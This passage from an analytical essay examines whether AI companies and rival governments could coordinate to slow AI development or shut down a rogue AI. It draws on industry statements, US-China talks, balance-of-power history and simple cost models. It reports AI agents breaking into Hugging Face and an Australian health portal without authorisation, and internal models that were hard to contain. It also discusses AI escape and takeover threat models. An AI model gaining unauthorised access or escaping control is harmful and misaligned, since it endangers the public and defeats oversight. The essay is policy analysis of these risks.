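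Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape its wording, so it was hardly a staff revolt. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they wanted the option to slow down, not a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement reads like an offer from players in a stag hunt, who would stop if others did. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could endorse it too, since doing so required no sacrifice and might slow its rivals.

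On September 6, Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry established shared safety standards.

Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a global arrangement. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. But he stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman promised the same access at OpenAI, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace*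 (2026). Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, said Amodei was right. But he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The rivals had matched the first step, which makes verification possible. The second step, limiting progress, raises problems under competition law, which restricts agreements between competitors. According to a Lawfare analysis, a company that pauses by itself raises little legal concern because it has made no agreement with anyone. The legal risk grows with the level of commitment, so companies are least willing to make the kind of pause that carries the least legal risk. The analysis also discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer would pause if its model failed a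 safety test, and other developers would pause work on similar models until the failed model was fixed.

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common industry standard on powerful AI models*. Anthropic's Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports.

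On November 22, Pachocki proposed more specifically that developers commit to common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not name a first limit or a starting date. Altman backed him, but a Reuters report on the proposal mentioned no response from any other developer, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Every company already measures perplexity, which would make a limit based on it easier to check. But such a limit could miss a model that became much better at hacking without predicting text any better, which may be why Pachocki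 also wanted other measurements.

Eight days later, Amodei asked for legislation instead. His plan would let the authorities block the training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. It would also require a 60-to-90-day wait before a much more capable model could help build its successors. Such a law would supply the penalty for defecting that is needed to resolve a prisoner's dilemma. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had no plan for controlling the regulators and that the leading companies would end up writing the rules. Representative Greg Casar thought the plan was too weak and called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* (2026).

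A company's public support for a law means little if the company also lobbies against it. New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and elsewhere. The following day, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to back.

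### Releases after July

The companies kept releasing stronger models throughout this period. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, three days before Pachocki's essay. On the day of the essay, the company also announced that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, by which time Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were also out.

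People who thought the industry was moving too fast were running companies that released frontier models every few weeks. Pacing the Frontier asked only for preparation, so these releases did not break any promise in it. Newer models are not always more dangerous, and Pachocki considered GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July attack. OpenAI had also paused some of its training in August and September.

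On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. "Many" could mean dozens of people or thousands, but these employees are best placed to know whether the models are safe to release.

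Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse and cost the company sales, but the model could still help its developer build the next one, so a company would give up less by withholding a model than by halting its development. Withholding is the wrong way to prevent a power grab, however, because a model that works on its developer's code and security has unusually good opportunities to escape. Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

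### Safety policies with an exception for rivals

Both companies have written policies on when they would hold a model back, and both have made exceptions for competition. Anthropic revised its policy to delay dangerous AI only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals Rather Than Delay Risky AI*, which quotes the wording from Axios.

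OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The company began rewriting the framework in August 2026. In September, Lehane wrote that the framework required OpenAI to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and he mentioned no exception for rivals' releases.

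Anthropic's clause resembles the race model's result for public information, in which the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. If the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the condition for holding back may rarely be met. Such exceptions can also trigger one another, since one company's release may free the next from its promise.

Such exceptions are defensible when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already get a powerful hacking model from one company, another company's restraint protects few people. The argument is much weaker for an AI power grab, because a second model that might try to seize power is an additional danger even if a rival has already recklessly deployed the first.

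### Did anyone pay for holding back?

On April 7, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. It gave the model only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software, though many customers would have wanted it. But the research group Epoch AI later judged the model to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, so Anthropic had less reason than usual to fear losing those customers to a rival. Nine weeks later, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards.

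The government then held the companies back for a time. Nolan reported in July that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it. Her account is brief and does not identify the legal order behind either restriction. If it is right, Washington can make a developer withdraw a leading model within weeks. That would be good evidence that governments can overcome competitive pressure, especially since officials soon imposed similar restrictions on a rival. But we can infer little from it about what Anthropic would have done by choice, and withdrawing a model from customers does not stop its use inside the company.

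In an earlier case, Anthropic chose to delay its first Claude model by roughly six months over safety, Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT before Claude was on sale, so the delay may have been very expensive, although nobody can know how an earlier Claude would have sold.

The clearest recent test of this pressure began in November 2026, when Anthropic postponed the main training of its next frontier model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. It also paused new frontier releases until it became better at detecting misuse. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Google released the last of its four new models in November,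 the month Anthropic had planned to start training.

Anthropic is giving up less than it would in a complete stop. It is continuing small-scale research and moving well over a hundred technical staff to safety and related work, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Thezvi's commentary *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* also cautions that Anthropic sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and at other times has had no choice.

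Anthropic is also trying out its own waiting period, during which a newly trained frontier model can be used for safety work but not to improve future models. The company chose 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of everyone. Part of the difference may be ordinary caution about a first trial, but it also roughly indicates how much more care a developer would take if its rivals had to do the same. Anthropic has said it will extend the training delay if its safeguards are not good enough by January, and extending it while competitors train their next models would hurt the company more than the first six weeks.

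## Rivalry between states

A government can order every AI developer on its territory to stop on the same day, but it can't order developers abroad to stop. If copies of an AI were running in both American and Chinese data centers, the two governments would have to act at the same time, even though each treats the other as its main competitor.

In international relations, states are said to balance when they build up their strength or join forces against a power that threatens them. Many states have failed to balance in time against a danger they saw coming, even though balance-of-power theory predicts that states will balance fairly reliably. The theory's reasoning is that a state strong enough to conquer one neighbor endangers all the others, and the same reasoning should apply to an AI that threatens every government.

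### Passing the buck

In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder compared two opposite mistakes. Before 1914, European powers tied themselves so tightly to their allies that a quarrel over Serbia pulled most of them into war. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each tried to leave stopping Germany to somebody else, which is called buck-passing. Christensen and Snyder traced the difference to what leaders believed about warfare. In 1914 they expected attackers to win quickly, so no state could risk letting an ally fall. By the 1930s they mostly thought defenders had the advantage, so each could expect the others to hold out for a long time.

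Besides getting the free ride described earlier, a buck-passer may hope that the fight will weaken its rival as well as the enemy. In September 1939, Stalin told Georgi Dimitrov, who led the Communist International, that he saw nothing wrong with Germany and the Western powers wearing each other down. France fell the following summer after six weeks of fighting. A year later, Germany attacked the Soviet Union, drawing on the resources of most of the continent.

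A government might make the same calculation about an AI that had spread mainly through a rival's data centers. The rival would lose some of its lead in AI with every server it switched off, and the government could wait and see what happened. If Christensen and Snyder are right, this is most tempting when leaders think the AI will be easy to contain. An AI that visibly crossed borders within days would look more like the danger leaders feared in 1914, and governments would have a strong reason to help one another at once. But a government that backs an ally unconditionally, as in 1914, may be pulled into a war with whichever country the ally blames.

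### Governments too divided to act

In *Unanswered Threats*, Randall Schweller (2004) looked inside states for the causes of what he called underbalancing. A state underbalances when it does too little or nothing about a dangerous aggressor that it cannot appease, even though its efforts are needed to deter or defeat that aggressor. Schweller identified four domestic factors. Agreement among leaders and unity within the leadership mainly affect whether a state is willing to act. Social cohesion and the government's security in office mainly affect whether the state can get the necessary money and sacrifices from its population.

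France was one of his main cases. On March 7, 1936, German troops marched into the Rhineland, a German border region that two treaties required Germany to keep free of soldiers.

| Factor | What it means | France in March 1936 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite consensus | Leaders agree that there is a threat and what to do about it | Many conservatives feared communism more than Germany, and 164 deputies had just voted against a pact with the Soviet Union |
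| Elite cohesion | Factions do not split the leadership | The cabinet was the eleventh since June 1932, and its ministers disagreed about using force |
| Social cohesion | Citizens accept the state's institutions and one another | Deadly riots by far-right leagues had brought down a government two years earlier |
| Government vulnerability | Whether the government could lose office by acting | A caretaker cabinet faced an election in seven weeks |

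France had the stronger army, but its chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, told ministers that a serious operation would require mobilization. The ministers did not want to call up a million men just before an election, and they feared for the currency. They appealed to the League of Nations, and the German troops stayed.

Domestic division was only part of the reason France held back. Britain had made clear it did not want to fight over the Rhineland, and the French army had no force ready for a small, quick operation, so a more united France might have done the same. Six months later, France was hardly less divided, but Léon Blum's left-wing government began a large rearmament program, which suggests that division may delay a response more often than it prevents one.

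The American government is also divided over AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored selling American chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hawkish. President Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", while Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A large attack could end such disagreements overnight, as Pearl Harbor ended the American debate over entering World War II. Germany's move into the Rhineland was harder to rally against because many people in Britain and France thought Germany was only moving troops within its own country. An AI that gradually took over a ministry's work, with the ministry's permission, would be just as easy to excuse.

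### How often coalitions stopped a rising power

Most of the evidence for balance-of-power theory comes from modern Europe. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and colleagues tested it on eight cases from outside modern Europe, covering more than 2,000 years. The cases included Assyria and its neighbors, the Greek cities that faced Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before and after its unification, and the Aztec and Inca empires.

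In most of these cases, one state came to dominate the others. The clearest case of successful resistance was the Greek victory over Persia in 480 and 479 BCE, and even then most Greek cities stayed out or sided with Persia. The victors' monument names only 31 of the several hundred cities. In *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), which covers a much longer period, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth found that balanced and lopsided systems were about equally common.

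Wohlforth and colleagues found several reasons for the failures. States left the work of resisting the rising state to others. They were slow to copy the reforms that had made it strong, often because those reforms threatened their own ruling groups. They were unsure which neighbor was the real danger, sometimes until it was too late. Whether a conqueror stayed dominant depended heavily on how well it could govern what it had taken and use it for the next war.

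All of this happened in ancient China, where seven large states were competing in the fourth century BCE. In the 350s, Qin, the westernmost, began registering households, promoting soldiers for success in battle, and replacing local nobles with appointed officials. The other states formed several coalitions against it. One, led by Qi, a rich eastern state, forced Qin to give back land in 296. But the members were also taking land from one another, and Qin kept offering them separate deals. In 284, several of them joined Qin in a war that crippled Qi, the state best placed to lead another coalition.

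In 260 BC, Qin trapped the army of Zhao, its strongest remaining opponent. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote more than a century later, Zhao was running out of food and asked Qi for grain. An adviser warned the king of Qi that Zhao protected his state as lips protect teeth. The king refused, and Zhao lost its army. The states of Wei and Chu sent troops three years later and saved Zhao's capital, so the outcome was not yet settled. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered its six rivals one after another. Qi was the last, and surrendered almost without a fight after its chief minister took money from Qin.

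This record is a poor basis for estimating the odds of stopping an AI. Historians know the most about regions that produced an empire, which may make balancing look less successful than it was. Qin also started as one of seven major powers, while an escaped AI would start with a tiny share of the world's resources. But a conqueror needed years to turn a new province into soldiers and taxes, while an AI could put a stolen server to work within minutes.

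It took six European coalitions more than twenty years to defeat revolutionary and then Napoleonic France. Their members could try again after several failures because none of the early defeats was final. Governments fighting an AI that doubled its resources every month might get only one attempt.

### Talks between the United States and China

The most important rivalry for AI today is between Washington and Beijing. Their contacts since 2023 have been marked by fear that one side will use cooperation to weaken the other. President Xi Jinping and Joe Biden's administration held the first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in 2023, which led to a meeting in Geneva the following year. The Los Angeles Times, citing four people who were there, reported that the Chinese delegation in Geneva dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export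 controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

Americans had suspicions of their own. China says it is more interested in putting AI to practical use than in racing towards human-level AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that people in the American AI community found this hard to believe and wondered whether China had a secret program. Washington also thinks in hindsight that earlier trade and hacking agreements with China put American companies at a disadvantage.

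The two governments still reached one agreement in 2024, made in Peru that November, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. This was relatively easy because neither had to give up anything it was known to want. Sullivan said he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but the team did not seem particularly interested until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. Seeing what the model could do apparently persuaded them more than the warnings in Geneva had.

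Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the US and China held an AI dialogue within their trade negotiations for the first time. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site udn. Having trade negotiators handle AI gives it senior attention but also ties it to disputes over tariffs and chips.

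Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Both governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), contained only a few sentences on the subject. The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

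According to Mint, Trump had asked American AI companies only weeks before not to slow down, so that the US would stay ahead of China. A country can want both a fast AI industry and an emergency line to its rival, but the request makes it harder to persuade China to pace its own developers. In a stag hunt like the one between companies, Beijing would stop only if it expected American developers to stop too, and the president had publicly asked them to continue.

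The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi told Trump that they should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has said what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details.

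Competition continued throughout. On November 16, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organizations rent in overseas data centers. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent calls American developers' lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Amodei and Pachocki had made a similar argument for staying at the frontier.

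The AI dialogue due in November was a separate meeting. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month, and udn gave the date as the 27th. It is not publicly known whether it took place or what, if anything, it settled.

Less prominent contacts between the US and Chinese militaries have continued despite the dispute over chips. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3, and naval officers discussed maritime safety in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Even if these meetings concern ships and aircraft, they could be useful in an AI emergency because officers would already know whom to call.

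### What the incident channel lacks

A government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The Senate has held a hearing on the incidents of 2026, but Congress has not passed such a rule, and the state laws apply mostly after harm has occurred.

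If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have used the channel on July 16 to ask whether the attacker was American. Officials in Washington could have answered honestly that they knew of no such operation, because OpenAI itself did not connect the attack to its agents until July 20. Four days later they would have had to correct themselves, and Chinese officials would have had good reason to doubt the next denial.

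The governments also need to agree on which incidents to report through the channel. Triolo suggested notifying the other country when an autonomous agent gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources there. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health data portal would have met Triolo's test if the portal had been Chinese, but probably not Chan's. Triolo's test is better for stopping an AI power grab because it can be met before any harm occurs, but it would produce many more alerts. By October, OpenAI alone had told over 100 organizations about unauthorized activity, and officials who get notices every few days may stop reading them carefully.

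The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who wanted to know how the text would define an incident and who would sit at each end. Triolo thought each side would need dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wanted messages about incidents affecting nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly.

Chinese commentators have raised similar points. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account run by China's state broadcaster, called for the November talks to settle which incidents countries must report, how soon, what information they must share, and what happens if they don't report. One example it gave was a model escaping or getting out of control. The Chinese delegation in Geneva had dismissed runaway AI as academic two years earlier, so this was a considerable change, although the commentary is not a government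 position.

The last of those points is probably the hardest to settle, because no court can fine the United States or China for staying silent. An honest report can also harm the country that makes it. To explain how an American agent broke into a Chinese network, Washington might have to reveal a security flaw it would rather keep secret, or show how it monitors its own companies. Triolo therefore thought the channel would last only if both sides could protect such information.

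### A danger to both governments

The failures of balancing described above involved human rivals, who often offered other rulers a share of the gains or at least survival. A rogue AI might threaten the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power as much as it threatened the American government, and neither could expect to recover its position later. The players in RAND's exercise wanted to work with China once they knew uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Governments that deeply distrusted each other have also cooperated to avoid a shared disaster.

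The best-known example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the leaders took hours to send, translate and decode. Eight months later, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, which opened on August 30, 1963. They chose text because speech is easier to misunderstand. Each side encrypted its messages with one-time code tapes that its embassy delivered to the other country, so neither had to reveal its own cipher methods.

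In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. The United States sent aircraft from its carriers in the Mediterranean to help. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership why the planes were in the air, in case Moscow mistook them for an American attack. An AI incident channel would let a state explain its response to an escaped AI agent in the same way, so that rivals would not mistake the response for an attack.

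The early hotline also had no agreed trigger. The United States and the Soviet Union waited until 1971, eight years after setting up the hotline, to promise to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could lead to war. The missing details of the US-China channel are therefore no reason to dismiss it, but eight years would be a very long time to settle them at the current pace of AI development.

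The comparison works less well when each government suspects the other of controlling the AI. In 1967, Johnson knew his pilots' orders, and Soviet ships watching the American fleet could compare his message with what the planes did. An American president might not know whether an AI was acting on its own, and Chinese officials would have no easy way to check. In The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either side would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A government may also decline to answer, as in February 2023, when China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

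An invented example shows how suspicion on both sides can prevent cooperation. Government A knows that it does not control the AI, but thinks that government B does with probability q. If the AI is rogue and both governments join a shutdown, A gains 60. If the AI is rogue and B stays out, A loses 30 by shutting down its own systems in vain. If B controls the AI, A loses x by exposing itself to an enemy. If r is the chance that an innocent B would join, A can expect to gain

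(1 − q)(90r − 30) − qx

and joins if this is above zero. The table shows how strongly A can suspect B and still join.

| Chance that an innocent B joins (r) | Highest suspicion (q) if exposure is severe (x = 90) | Highest suspicion (q) if exposure is slight (x = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 86% |
| 70% | 27% | 77% |
| 50% | 14% | 60% |
| 40% | 6% | 38% |

B has the same problem, because it cannot see inside A either. Suppose both are innocent, each thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is not, and exposure is severe. Both would be better off if they both joined, and each would join if it were sure that an innocent partner would. But each will join only if it thinks an innocent partner is at least 58 percent likely to do so. If A believes that B strongly suspects it, A may stay out even though it only modestly suspects B. A shared danger is therefore not enough to make them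 cooperate, even though neither wants to free ride.

Reducing what each government has to expose helps much more. If x falls from 90 to 10, a government that thinks the other is only 50 percent likely to join can still cooperate when its suspicion is as high as 60 percent. Inspecting each other's data centers or sharing details of network defenses would expose a lot. It would be much safer for each government to shut down infected computers on its own territory at an agreed hour and share only the addresses that the AI was using. Each could check part of the result by watching whether attacks from the other's networks stopped.

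Visible damage in both countries might also reduce suspicion. If the AI had disabled Chinese ports as well as American power stations, each government would have better evidence of the other's innocence than any hotline message could provide. Attacks concentrated on one country would leave much more doubt. Even with little suspicion, each government might first give up the data centers it could most easily spare, because it would badly want the computing power if the other turned out to be lying.

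## The cost of switching off systems people depend on

Even a government with no rival to fear might hesitate to switch off an AI that its hospitals, banks and ministries rely on. As people hand more work to a system, shutting it down does them more harm, and they will want stronger evidence before ordering a shutdown.

### How much proof a shutdown needs

Let p be the probability that an AI will take control if it stays on, L the loss that the decision-maker would count if it did, and C the cost of shutting it down. If a shutdown would reliably prevent the takeover, it is worthwhile when

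p × L > C,

so the decision-maker should act once p passes the threshold

p* = C / L.

Suppose L is 50 percent of a year's output. If the AI does only a few useful jobs and switching it off would cost 1 percent of output, p* is 2 percent. If most offices and factories have come to rely on it and that cost, C, has risen to 15 percent, p* is 30 percent. A 10 percent chance of a takeover would justify switching it off in the first case but not in the second.

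Half a year's output is a low estimate of the loss from a takeover. Someone who expected to lose everything for good might count ten years of output, and would then accept the 15 percent cost once p reached 1.5 percent. Dependence is therefore a bigger obstacle when decision-makers think they could live with the AI's victory, or when they doubt that a shutdown would work. If a shutdown had only a one in three chance of stopping the AI, the 30 percent threshold would rise to 90 percent.

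Waiting for better evidence can make a shutdown harder to justify. Suppose C starts at 1 percent of output and doubles every year, while the investigators' estimate of p starts at 1 percent and rises by 5 percentage points a year.

| Year | Cost of shutdown (C) | Proof required (p*) | Estimate of p | Is a shutdown worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 1% | No |
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 6% | Yes |
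| 2 | 4% | 8% | 11% | Yes |
| 3 | 8% | 16% | 16% | Break-even |
| 4 | 16% | 32% | 21% | No |
| 5 | 32% | 64% | 26% | No |

A government that waited in year 2 to be surer would have almost twice as much reason for suspicion by year 4, but it could no longer justify a shutdown. Had it foreseen this, it would have acted earlier. The example assumes that evidence arrives steadily, but an open attack could raise p from 21 to 95 percent overnight. Delay is most dangerous when an AI gains control slowly and each new piece of evidence is ambiguous.

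The decision-maker may also bear much of the cost of a shutdown but little of the loss from a takeover. Suppose a company would pay half the cost of a shutdown but counts only a twentieth of L as its own loss. If C were 1 percent of output, the company would act only once p reached 20 percent, ten times the threshold for society as a whole. If C were 15 percent, no evidence would be enough, because even a certain takeover would cost the company less than the shutdown. Compensation would reduce the company's share of the cost, and a law like the proposed AI Kill Switch Act could take the decision away from the company. The threat of lawsuits would help less, since nobody could collect damages after a successful takeover.

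Officials have a similar problem. If a minister ordered a shutdown, people would see the canceled operations and frozen payments but not the takeover it had prevented.

### When services stop

Operational dependence means that daily work stops when a system does. Microsoft's outage on November 12 and 13, 2026, gives a rough idea of the consequences. Its email and calendar service failed for nearly a day, which also disrupted its AI assistant, Copilot. According to Barik's *Microsoft global outage*, British police had trouble receiving online crime reports, and the failure affected government email in Japan and Singapore. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated that the outage affected 420 million people and cost employers and users about $7 billion, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026).

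The world produces roughly $300 billion of goods and services a day, so the outage cost about 2 percent of a day's output. If losses continued at that rate for a year, C would be about 2 percent of annual output and p* about 4 percent, much closer to the low end of the example than the high end.

But people could work around this outage. The police asked them to phone about urgent matters, most Teams calls and messages still worked, and Indian airlines that lost email support kept flying. An AI that had taken over the work itself would be harder to do without, especially if the people who used to do that work had left. Each day of a longer shutdown might do more harm as backlogs grew, or less as people adapted.

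Most companies probably do not depend heavily on AI agents yet. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which almost a quarter of companies already using AI said they used agents at least moderately. The share among all companies must be lower. But a few systems may still be very hard to stop, and the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise did not know which ones they could safely unplug. Officials who don't know this may assume that every system is unsafe to unplug, or switch off one that keeps patients alive.

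### Savings and debts tied to AI

People who never use AI can still depend on it financially. In July 2026, Axios reported that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth was in those shares. A shutdown could reduce the value of people's pensions even if it did not affect their jobs.

Talk of slowing AI development was enough to make investors sell, even though nobody had proposed switching off the models customers were using. On September 14, the first trading day after Amodei called for pacing, an index of American chip companies fell 5.1 percent and the Japanese investor SoftBank lost as much as 13.2 percent, according to Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026). Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) pointed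 out that a pause in development would leave existing models running, and one expected no material slowdown in the companies' growth.

Such losses could spread to the wider economy. In July, the Bank of England calculated that a sharp fall in share prices, set off by AI stocks, could reduce British output by as much as 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). If that were the whole cost of a shutdown, p* would be 4.4 percent. In November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI companies' financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. The companies building AI data centers were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England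 sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

A shutdown might also raise governments' borrowing costs just as they needed money to deal with it. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reports that investors' hopes for growth now rest partly on AI, so disappointment could also affect the market for government debt. By late November, however, major share indices had fallen by 4 to 6 percent over three months without much effect on other markets.

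Not all of these losses would belong in C. Investors would probably sell AI shares on learning that an AI had tried to seize power, whether or not anyone switched it off. C should include only the additional fall caused by the shutdown, and a successful shutdown might even reassure investors. Financial dependence therefore gives officials a stronger reason to keep an attack quiet than to leave the AI running. But secrecy would hurt the defense by preventing common knowledge of the threat. Governments can limit a panic without hiding its cause, for instance by closing the stock exchanges, which in the United States stayed closed for four trading days after the September 11 attacks.

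### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

An institution becomes administratively dependent on a system when it rearranges its staff and procedures around the system until it struggles to work or make decisions without it. The American government tested its own dependence in 2026, when it ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over its refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon six months because the technology was already part of military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had offered Claude to all its staff only in December, told them at once that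 it was disabling the service, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

The Pentagon took longer. In March, users there warned that replacing Claude could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). The six-month deadline passed in late August. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models. The Pentagon announced on October 5 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, just over seven months after the order.

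Accounts of those months conflict. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's statement that Maven, the military's main platform for organizing intelligence, had switched to other models months earlier. Sources told the BBC, in a report carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, that Claude was still part of Maven and that the military was using it in operations against Iran as late as the week before the announcement. The MyJoyOnline article also quotes Lauren Kahn, a former defense official, who said such tools are "not just plug and play". Michael had a reason to make the transition sound smooth, and most of the BBC's sources were anonymous.

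The Pentagon officially called Anthropic a risk to national security, then kept using its model, Claude, in a war for months. But the label came out of a contract dispute, and there is no sign that officials thought Claude was trying to seize power. If they had, they might have switched it off within hours and accepted the damage. The war also started the day after the order, which was a particularly bad time to change tools. The episode is better evidence of how hard it is to replace a system than of how much disruption officials would accept to do it.

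It also suggests that users can exaggerate that cost. The Pentagon finished in well under half the 18 months that users had predicted. Officials deciding on an emergency shutdown would have to ask the people who know the system best, and some of those people would not want to lose it.

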